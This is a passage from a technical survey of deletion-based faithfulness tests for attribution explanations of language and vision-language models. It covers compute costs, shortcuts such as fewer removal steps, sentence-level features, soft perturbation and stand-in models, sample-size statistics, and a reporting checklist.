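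Comparing methods on a large data set of short answers is still possible. With 1,000 inputs, sending one request per input at each step estimates the average probability with a standard error of at most 0.016, because the errors on individual inputs average out. This doesn't work for log-probabilities, since an answer that never appears would count as having a probability of zero, which has no logarithm. It also can't be used to check the explanation of a single prediction.

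### Deletion tests on language models in 2026

#### DeltaTrace

Liang and colleagues tested their explanation method, DeltaTrace, on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. The 1,243 examples include searches for facts planted in a long text, mathematics problems and questions that require combining several facts. To explain a response, DeltaTrace runs the model on the original prompt and on a version that replaces the tokens under study with end-of-sequence tokens. A backward pass then divides the difference in the response's log-probability among the replaced tokens.

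The deletion test replaces the highest-ranked tokens with the same end-of-sequence token that DeltaTrace's explanation uses. It does this in 20 steps and scores the fixed response 21 times. Using the same token in both may favour DeltaTrace, just as matching the replacement rules helped Shapley values in Blücher and colleagues' experiment.

Testing one method on all the examples takes 26,103 passes. Comparing seven methods takes about 175,000 passes if they share the scores for the intact inputs, slightly more than in the 70-billion-parameter example. If prompt and response together averaged 4,000 tokens, the seven-method comparison would take about 8 GPU-hours on an 8-billion-parameter model at the speed assumed earlier.

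Producing the explanations took much less computation. DeltaTrace needed 11.4 seconds for 16 examples on Qwen3-8B, or about 0.7 seconds each. FlashTrace, an earlier method that follows influence back through the response, needed 12.2 seconds. Since DeltaTrace uses two forward passes and one backward pass, testing an explanation with 21 forward passes takes several times as much computation as producing it.

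On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the best deletion score on 10 of 13 tasks. FlashTrace scored better on the other three, which require two, four or eight planted facts at once, but DeltaTrace found more of the planted facts on all three. With four facts, DeltaTrace's top 10% of tokens contained 47% of the relevant text, compared with 40% for FlashTrace. The comparison is not exact, because FlashTrace used three tracing steps to find the facts but only one in the deletion test. The same pattern appeared on Qwen3.5-9B, though, which is a reason not to rely on the deletion score alone when planted evidence is available.

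Liang et al. and Yuan et al. also smooth their curves by replacing each score with the lowest so far. This hides any rise in the score after a removal. For example, scores of 1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0 become 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 and 0. The area under the curve falls from 0.575 to 0.475, which makes the ranking look better.

#### Jacobian Scopes

The test takes much less compute when the model predicts only one token. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to explain next-token predictions. It tests six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on 1,000 passages from each of two data sets. In the first, the model predicts the last word of a story passage. The second contains German texts with English translations.

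They replaced the vectors of the top 5, 10 and 20% of tokens with zeros and recorded the change in the log-probability of the correct next token. They combined the three changes with the trapezoidal rule and kept the negative sign, so a more negative AOPC is better, the reverse of the usual convention. An evaluator could not replace the vectors through a service that accepts only text.

On one example, a forward pass took 0.069 seconds and a backward pass 0.027 seconds on an RTX A4000, a workstation graphics card. The backward pass was fast partly because it did not compute gradients for the model's parameters, which only training requires. At that speed, scoring one attribution method on 1,000 passages at three removal levels would take about three and a half minutes. Explaining a passage with integrated gradients, computed at 20 points, would take about nine times as long as scoring the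 explanation.

The new methods did significantly better than the best existing method in 10 of 12 combinations of model and data set. The clear exception was Gemma-3 4B on translation, where integrated gradients did better.

#### Pruned models

Testing many versions of a model can take more compute than testing one large model. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* studies five language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and removes up to 16 attention layers from each, one at a time. This gives 17 versions of each model, counting the original. The study explains predictions on eight data sets with LIME and KernelSHAP, and repeats everything with three random seeds because both methods use random sampling.

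With 200 inputs from each data set, the design requires 816,000 attributions. Computing comprehensiveness and sufficiency at the top 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% of tokens takes ten passes per attribution, about 8 million in total. If each attribution used 500 altered inputs, producing the explanations would take 408 million passes, 50 times as many as testing them. Computation limited the sample size, and most of it probably went into producing the explanations. Using all 11,533 inputs would have taken about seven times as much computation.

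The study finds that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can change considerably after pruning even when accuracy stays about the same. But each pruned version is a different model, so its range of reachable scores may have changed too. Checking this with NAOPC would require finding the limits for every version and input, which would take about 7 billion passes for inputs of 100 tokens and a beam of five.

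#### Small models with an expensive explanation

Shilpika and colleagues ran their deletion test on six models with 137 million to 1.7 billion parameters, using seven prompts and fixed responses. Seven prompts are too few to rank explanation methods with any confidence.

Most of the computation in the paper goes into the explanation. The method measures a token's importance by averaging the response's probability over every vocabulary token that could replace it, weighted by how well each replacement fits the rest of the prompt. With Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, a 40-token prompt needs about 5 million passes. The paper acknowledges that this takes a lot of GPU time and suggests considering only the most likely replacements. On models this small, a 40-step deletion test would add almost nothing to the total.

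### Deletion tests on vision-language models

A vision-language model takes both an image and a text, so evaluators can remove parts of either. Yuan and colleagues tested explanations of the reasoning written by three models, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL and the 8-billion-parameter InternVL3.5. Each model answered each question from six benchmarks once, in at most 2,048 tokens, and the researchers kept that response fixed during the evaluation.

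At each step they blurred the selected image regions, replaced the selected question tokens with padding, and processed the altered image again from the start. To save passes, they divided the tokens into at most 20 groups, so a curve takes up to 21 passes. They measured deletion and insertion, both for the image alone and for image and text together, so each explanation needs four curves, or up to 84 passes.

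MMStar, one of the benchmarks, has 1,500 questions. Testing eight explanation methods on all of them would take about a million passes for one model. For an 8-billion-parameter model processing 3,000 tokens per pass, that is about 34 GPU-hours at the assumed speed, more than half as many as in the 70-billion-parameter example.

The proposed method, VTRACE, took about 0.26 seconds to explain a whole response on a graphics card with 96 GB of memory, so nearly all the computation goes into testing it. Explaining takes a larger share with AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, because it needs one backward pass for each response token, or 2,000 passes for a 2,000-token response. At about 3,000 tokens, AttnLRP also used 87 GB of memory, compared with 31 GB for VTRACE.

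Bousselham and colleagues used larger samples of 5,000 ImageNet photographs and 1,000 image-question pairs from VQAv2. They tested four vision-language models, including LLaVA-1.5 and PaliGemma. They replaced the top-ranked pixels with the average colour in steps of 10%, up to 90%, and then repeated the test starting with the lowest-ranked pixels. Each explanation therefore requires 18 altered images plus the intact one.

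The score is the perplexity of the correct answer, which is the inverse of $f$ in the formula above. The method divides this score by the perplexity for the intact image and takes the area under the resulting curve. When the most relevant pixels are removed first, a larger area is better, because removing them should make the correct answer less probable.

Explaining a photograph with LLaVA-1.5 took 0.45 seconds with raw attention weights, 0.71 seconds with the new method, DEX-AR, and 15.3 seconds with iterated integrated attributions, the slowest method. At those rates, 5,000 photographs would take about 38 minutes, one hour and 21 hours, respectively.

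A test can be uninformative even with a large sample. Under the paper's formula, an answer whose perplexity never changes scores 0.9, because the curve stays at 1 from 0 to 90% removal. On VQAv2 with LLaVA-1.5, the eight methods scored between 0.88 and 0.93 when the most relevant pixels were removed first. Covering the pixels hardly changed the answer's perplexity for any method, perhaps because the question alone often makes one answer likely. Testing more images would give more precise estimates of the small differences between methods, but would not make those differences larger.

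### Model size and sample size

The six studies differ widely in how many inputs they use and how finely they remove features.

| Study | Model parameters | Inputs | Removal levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues (DeltaTrace) | 8 and 9 billion | 1,243 | 20 |
| Liu and colleagues (Jacobian Scopes) | 1 to 4 billion | 1,000 per data set | 3 |
| *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* | 4 to 8 billion | 200 per data set | 5 |
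| Shilpika and colleagues | 0.137 to 1.7 billion | 7 prompts | varies with the prompt |
| Yuan and colleagues (VTRACE) | 4 and 8 billion | six benchmarks, MMStar with 1,500 questions | up to 20 |
| Bousselham and colleagues (DEX-AR) | up to about 7 billion | 5,000 images; 1,000 image-question pairs | 9 |

None of these studies tests a model with more than 9 billion parameters, and Basu and Chakraborty's tests of token attributions stop at 8 billion. The deletion test itself is still practical on larger models. With 4,000 tokens per pass, Liang and colleagues' comparison of seven methods would take about 68 GPU-hours on a 70-billion-parameter model. Producing the explanations may be harder, because gradient methods need a lot of memory and methods such as LIME need many passes.

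## Cheaper ways to measure and what each gives up

Evaluators can run fewer forward passes by measuring fewer points on each curve, removing larger pieces of the input or testing fewer inputs. They can also replace the curve with a simpler test, or the model with a smaller one. Testing a smaller random sample of inputs only makes the result less precise, but the other shortcuts can change which explanation method ranks first.

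### Fewer removal steps

Using the five *ERASER* cutoffs reduces the number of passes for a 100-token text from 100 to five. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) uses only three cutoffs, at 10, 20 and 50%. If two methods' curves cross, which method scores better can depend on where the cutoffs fall.

For example, two rankings might order the same 100 tokens differently. Ranking A starts with the most influential token, so the score drops by 0.4 at the first removal, then stays the same through the 50th. Ranking B starts with weak tokens, and its drop stays at 0.1 until the 25th removal raises it to 0.8.

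| Removals included in the average | Passes | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 10, 20, 50 | 5 | **0.40** | 0.24 |
| 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 5 | 0.40 | **0.52** |
| every removal from 1 to 50 | 50 | 0.40 | **0.46** |

A wins with the *ERASER* cutoffs because four of the five come before the curves cross. Even if the evaluator plots the five points to scale and joins them with straight lines, A still leads by 0.40 to 0.31, because there is no measurement between 20 and 50 removals.

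A may still be the better explanation for someone who reads only the top few words. When one curve is at least as high as the other at every step, no choice of cutoffs can reverse their ranking.

A few extra passes can settle some of these cases. If the drop never shrinks as more tokens are removed, every value between 20 and 50 removals must lie between the values at those two points. The five *ERASER* measurements therefore put B's average over the first 50 removals between 0.11 and 0.52, a range that includes A's 0.40. Two more measurements of B, at 35 and 27 removals, narrow the range to between 0.44 and 0.52, so seven passes are enough to show that B scores higher than A. These limits fail if the model's score for the class rises after a removal, as it can when the removed token was evidence against the class.

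### Larger features

Removing sentences instead of tokens shortens the curve without skipping any of its steps. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, explain a language model's answer by scoring the sentences of the documents in its prompt. Their deletion test, the top-$k$ log-probability drop, removes the $k$ highest-scoring sentences $T_k$ from the context $C$ and measures how much less probable the original response $R$ to the query $Q$ becomes:

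$$\text{drop}_k = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus T_k, Q)$$

They use $k$ = 1, 3 and 5, so each explanation needs three altered inputs however long the context is. The contexts averaged 32 sentences for news articles and 166 for Wikipedia articles, and the longest had 872. Because they explain each sentence of the response separately, a four-sentence response needs twelve altered inputs.

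This test takes little enough compute to run on large models. Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran it on Llama-3-70B with 1,000 examples from each of two data sets. Their explanation method fits a sparse linear model to the response's probability under random removals, and they used only 32 removals per explanation on this model to limit compute.

A sentence-level test cannot show whether an explanation found the right word within a sentence. A fixed $k$ also covers a larger share of a shorter text. Five sentences make up 15% of the average news article but 3% of the average Wikipedia article.

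To test a method that scores tokens, the evaluator must also combine the token scores into sentence scores. Suppose one sentence has 5 tokens that score 0.2 each, and another has 30 tokens that score 0.05 each. Adding the scores ranks the long sentence first (1.5 against 1.0), but averaging them ranks the short one first (0.2 against 0.05). Cohen-Wang and colleagues add up the attention weights in each sentence, which may favour long sentences.

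If only a few sentences matter, several methods may find them all. In one comparison in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025), removing three segments chosen by the new method caused a drop of 0.994, while removing three chosen by SHAP caused a drop of 0.992 and removing three at random caused a drop of 0.269. Both methods clearly beat chance, but their scores are too close for the test to tell them apart.

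How much detail a coarse test loses depends on the task. In *AttriBoT*, Liu and colleagues removed paragraphs and single sentences from questions that draw on several documents. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the effect of removing a paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the summed effects of removing its sentences one at a time. They therefore compute attributions with fewer passes by testing paragraphs first, then only the sentences in the highest-scoring paragraphs. An evaluator could also start a deletion test with paragraphs and use finer steps only where attribution methods disagree.

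#### Sharing the altered inputs

Besides the top-$k$ drop, *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes another test for this kind of attribution, the linear datamodeling score. The evaluator removes random sets of sentences from the context and records the probability of the response each time. The attribution's prediction for each altered context is the sum of the remaining sentences' scores. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the recorded probabilities.

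The altered contexts don't depend on the attribution, so the same runs can be used to score every method. With 32 random removals per input, comparing eight methods takes 32 passes, and adding a ninth requires no more. Computing the top-$k$ drop at three values of $k$ takes 24 passes for eight methods and three more for each new one.

In exchange, the test gives less information about the top of the ranking, because each random removal takes out about half the sentences. It may also favour the ContextCite method, which learns its scores by predicting the effects of the same kind of random removal.

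### Fewer inputs

Testing 200 inputs instead of 1,000 saves four-fifths of the passes, including those that produce the explanations. The number of inputs needed to tell two methods apart depends on how much the difference between their scores varies from input to input. If the differences have a standard deviation of $s$, their average over $n$ inputs has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{n}$. A 95% confidence interval excludes zero when the observed average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

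Setting $\delta$ equal to 1.96 standard errors is not enough, because the observed average falls below the true one about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, $\delta$ has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

$$n = \left( \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\, s}{\delta} \right)^2$$

| True difference in AOPC | Inputs needed if $s$ = 0.10 | Inputs needed if $s$ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
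| 0.05 | 32 | 126 |
| 0.02 | 196 | 784 |
| 0.01 | 784 | 3,136 |

Detecting a difference in AOPC half as large takes four times as many inputs. Very few inputs are enough to distinguish two methods that differ by 0.05, but a difference of 0.01 may not be worth the forward passes needed to detect it.

Pairing the inputs reduces the number needed more when the two methods' scores are more strongly correlated. If each method's scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and their correlation is $\rho$, the variance of the paired differences is $s^2 = 2\sigma^2(1 - \rho)$. A paired comparison therefore needs $1 - \rho$ times as many inputs as one that tests each method on its own sample. At the correlations that Tomsett and colleagues found, this is between a third and about half as many.

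Comparing many methods requires more inputs. Eight methods form 28 pairs, and even if all eight were equally good, 95% intervals would falsely show a difference in one or two pairs on average. Dividing the 5% error rate among the 28 pairs makes such errors unlikely but roughly doubles the number of inputs needed.

#### Stopping early

The evaluator doesn't know $s$ or $\delta$ in advance, but can add inputs in random order and stop once the interval for the average difference excludes zero. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, use such a procedure to decide whether a cheap model's explanations are good enough to replace those of an expensive one. After each new input they recompute

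$$\bar{d} \pm t \, \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\bar{d}$ and $s_d$ are the mean and standard deviation of the paired differences so far, and $t$ is the multiplier for a 99% interval. They stop when the whole interval lies on one side of zero, or after 50 inputs.

Checking repeatedly makes it more likely that one method will look better by chance. If two methods are equally good, checking an ordinary 95% interval at five evenly spaced points will wrongly favor one of them about 14% of the time. Using 2.41 standard errors instead of 1.96 brings this back to 5%. Liu, Yu and colleagues don't make this adjustment, although in their tests 98.9% of the approvals were correct on average.

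Early stopping also tends to exaggerate the difference, because the test stops when the observed average happens to be large. If the inputs run out while the interval still includes zero, the test is inconclusive, and the methods may still differ.

### A single removal

The deletion test that needs the least compute removes the top-ranked feature and checks whether the model's decision changes. It takes one pass per explanation, but it usually gives the explanations being compared the same result, which is why it did so badly in Chan and colleagues' comparison of metrics.

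Ties also increase the number of inputs needed. Suppose method A's top word flips 10% of decisions and method B's flips 8%, with 5% flipping under both. Only 8% of the inputs then distinguish the methods, and an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 1,560 inputs, or 1,560 passes per method. Five-step AOPC would take 980 passes per method if the methods differed by 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.10, as in the table.

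*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) averages the decision flips over every possible number of removed portions. This saves no passes compared with AOPC, but it needs only the model's answer, not its probabilities, so it works with services that return only text. The paper also compares explanations made of single tokens with those made of longer spans. The top spans usually contain more tokens, and an explanation could score well just by deleting more text, so the paper removes the same number of unique tokens for every type of explanation.

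### Soft perturbation

Soft perturbation uses each token's attribution score to decide how much of the token to remove, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose cutoffs. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* introduced two such measures, soft normalized sufficiency (Soft-NS) and soft normalized comprehensiveness (Soft-NC). For Soft-NS, the evaluator keeps each number in a token's internal vector with a probability equal to the token's attribution score, which lies between 0 and 1, and sets the rest to zero. For Soft-NC, the score is the probability of setting each number to zero. For both measures, the evaluator then divides the result by the effect of zeroing the whole input.

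If each measure uses one random mask, the pair needs two passes per explanation, plus one pass on the zeroed input that all methods share. Ordinary comprehensiveness and sufficiency need ten passes per explanation with five cutoffs each.

In tests with five attribution methods and four data sets, Soft-NC scored real attributions above random ones 52.9% of the time, compared with 39.4% for the version with cutoffs. Soft-NS did so 46.2% of the time, compared with 34.9% for its version with cutoffs. These rates are surprisingly low, since guessing would be right half the time, possibly because the formulas count any rise in the model's probability as no change, which can create ties.

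#### Rewarding larger scores

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that a method can do better on Soft-NS and Soft-NC by giving high attribution scores overall. Higher scores keep more of the text under Soft-NS, which brings the output closer to the original, and remove more of it under Soft-NC, which increases the drop.

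Huang and Chan tested a version for text generation that keeps or zeroes each token's whole vector. On film reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average and had a Soft-NS of 0.132. DeepLIFT, a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation, kept 20 words and scored 0.087. Value zeroing, which measures the effect of zeroing one token at a time, kept 8 words and scored 0.032. Only their own method, Grad-ELLM, scored above random, with 0.138 and 62 words.

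Their correction makes every method keep the same expected share of words, $\pi$. They raise all of a method's scores $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens. Averaged over retention rates from 5 to 95%, random scores fell to last place for sufficiency on the same film reviews.

The linear example with weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 shows both the problem and the limits of the correction. The table gives the average Soft-NS over all random masks.

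| Attribution scores | Expected share kept | Soft-NS | Soft-NS at $\pi$ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.6, 0.2, 0.8 | 50% | 0.60 | **0.60** |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 | 25% | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 70% | **0.70** | 0.50 |

The correction moves the attribution that gives every feature the same score from first place to last. The first two attributions are proportional to each other and rank the features identically, but they receive different corrected scores because raising scores to a power changes their relative sizes. AOPC would give them the same score.

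The correction also cancels the reduction in compute. Huang and Chan use 19 retention rates and average 15 random masks at each, so one measure takes 285 passes per predicted token. Using one retention rate would reduce this to 15, but the result could depend on the rate. In their experiments, most methods beat random scores only when $\pi$ was above about 0.5, so their curves crossed the random one.

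Other work, including *Noiser* (2025), still uses the uncorrected measures. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* divides each soft score by a random baseline's score, but this does not make different methods keep the same share of the text.

### Smaller stand-in models

Running the test on an 8-billion-parameter model instead of a 70-billion-parameter one cuts the compute for each pass by a factor of about nine. The ranking of two explanation methods carries over only if the average difference between their scores has the same sign on both models.

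This would be certain if each method ranked the features identically on both models, and if the large model's output after every removal were a fixed positive multiple of the small model's, plus a constant for each input. Real models won't meet these conditions exactly. Small deviations matter little when one method is far ahead, but they can easily reverse a close comparison.

Good evidence suggests that related models often rely on the same parts of a text. Liu and colleagues had smaller Llama models score a 70-billion-parameter model's responses, removing a single sentence from the text each time. The effects correlated with those in the large model at 0.94 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.88 for the 1-billion-parameter model. But these results cover only single removals, and a few very influential sentences can produce a high correlation even if the models disagree about the rest.

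Liu, Yu and colleagues used small models to explain the answers of larger ones such as GPT-4o. They accepted a small model only if it passed the sequential test described above, and used its explanations only for inputs where both models gave the same answer. These explanations predicted the large model's behaviour on altered inputs at least 90% as accurately as its own explanations did, and cost up to 88% less. The researchers warn that the small and large models may match less closely on tasks that need complex reasoning. Their results support using a small model's explanations for a large model, but they didn't test whether explanation methods rank in the same order on both.

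Huang and Chan test this more directly by evaluating the same methods on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Averaged over five data sets, Grad-ELLM ranked first on both models under the corrected comprehensiveness measure. DeepLIFT came second on the smaller model but fell just below random scores on the larger one, at 0.370 against 0.377. Attention ranked first for sufficiency only on the larger model.

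The gap between DeepLIFT and random is too small to support a strong conclusion, and the models differed in more than size because the researchers compressed the large one to 4 bits per parameter. Grad-ELLM's consistent first place is weaker evidence than it seems, because they chose its number of layers by trying several options and keeping the one that scored best on these same measures.

Basu and Chakraborty's deletion results include another within-family comparison, between an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and the smaller Llama 3.2. The table shows how often attention beat random sets of tokens.

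| Data set | Llama 3.2 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 53.2% | 53.2% |
| e-SNLI | 86.4% | 85.2% |
| AG News | 56.0% | 47.5% |
| IMDB | 71.3% | 52.5% |

The smaller model's results predict the larger model's very well on the first two data sets but poorly on the last two. On AG News, attention does better than chance on the smaller model but worse than chance on the larger one. Basu and Chakraborty advise practitioners to check faithfulness on the exact configuration they use. Edin and colleagues' normalized scores support this advice, since they also differed between models trained on the same data.

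Some researchers test an explanation method by checking whether its attributions agree between models. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) describes work by Ding and Koehn that compares a model's attributions with those of its distilled version, a smaller model trained to imitate it. However, two models can give the same answers for different reasons, and a faithful method should then give them different attributions.

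A stand-in is therefore most useful for trying out settings and dropping methods that do far worse than the rest. The evaluator still needs to compare the remaining methods on the original model.

### Learned predictors

Another option would be to train a network to predict the AOPC score from the input and the attribution, without any removals. No published work seems to do this. Existing work, such as *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (2023), trains networks to predict the attributions themselves, so producing explanations takes less compute but testing them does not.

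Unlike a predictor of attributions, a predictor of AOPC would mostly be used to score new explanation methods, whose attributions may not resemble any in its training data. Developers could also tune a method to raise its predicted AOPC without improving its real AOPC.

Measuring part of the sample on the real model would correct for such errors. The same technique works with a stand-in model. The evaluator measures the difference between two methods on $N$ inputs with the stand-in, and on a random $n$ of them with the real model. The estimate is

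$$\hat{\delta} = \bar{d}_{\text{real}, n} + b \, \big( \bar{d}_{\text{stand-in}, N} - \bar{d}_{\text{stand-in}, n} \big)$$

where each $\bar{d}$ is an average difference, and $b$ is the slope from a regression of the real differences on the stand-in's. The second term corrects for a subsample that happens to favour one method. If the two sets of differences are unrelated, $b$ is close to zero and the stand-in has little influence.

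The saving depends on the correlation between the two sets of differences. If the correlation is 0.7, running 1,000 inputs on the stand-in reduces the number needed on the real model from 196 to about 111. With a 70-billion-parameter model and a 1-billion-parameter stand-in, total compute falls by more than a third. With an 8-billion-parameter stand-in, the total rises, because the 1,000 extra inputs take as much compute as 114 on the large model.

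### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose an evaluator can run at most 20,000 forward passes on a 70-billion-parameter model that classifies documents of 4,000 tokens. These passes take about eight GPU-hours at the speed assumed in the previous section. The evaluator wants to compare four explanation methods and a random ranking in both removal orders, with one placeholder token as the replacement. Each input then takes one pass plus ten for every removal step.

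| Removal steps | Passes per input | Inputs | Smallest difference likely to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,001 | 19 | 0.064 |
| 20 | 201 | 99 | 0.028 |
| 10 | 101 | 198 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 51 | 392 | 0.014 |

The last column is the difference between two methods that the evaluator has an 80% chance of detecting if $s$ is 0.10. $s$ may be larger when there are very few steps, so the difference in the last row is probably too small.

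A hundred steps per input would leave too few inputs to tell methods apart unless they were very different. A sensible start is a pilot with 20 randomly chosen inputs and 20 evenly spaced steps, which takes 4,020 passes. The pilot gives a rough value for $s$ and shows whether the average curves cross.

If the curves cross, the evaluator can use the remaining passes to run 158 more inputs with ten steps each. The pilot already includes those ten steps, so its 20 inputs bring the total to 178, enough to detect a difference of about 0.021. If the curves don't cross, five steps should be enough, and the same number of passes covers 158 inputs under two replacement rules. Adding a second rule is more useful than gaining precision under one, because changing the rule can reverse a ranking.

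These numbers assume that the explanations themselves take few passes, as gradients and attention do. If two of the methods are LIME and KernelSHAP, with 500 passes each per input, and the budget has to cover those passes, it allows 18 inputs with ten removal steps or 16 with twenty. The evaluator then needs a larger budget or fewer methods.

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for studies that use attributions, because the results depend on assumptions that readers rarely see. An AOPC score depends on further settings, which the evaluator should report as well. For the version of this test with ten steps, they are:

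| Setting | What to report |
|---|---|
| Model | exact version and numerical precision |
| Score | probability of the originally predicted class |
| Features | single tokens |
| Replacement rule | which placeholder, and that there is no random fill |
| Removal | both orders, at 10, 20, … 100% of tokens |
| Average | mean drop, without step 0 |
| Inputs | 178 random documents, including 20 from the pilot |
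| Stopping rule | sample size fixed after the pilot |
| Comparison | paired differences with intervals, and the number of pairs compared |
| Random baseline | one random order per document |
| Explanations | settings and number of passes for each method |

Publishing the score for each document at each removal step would also let readers recompute the averages with other cutoffs or conventions without rerunning the model.
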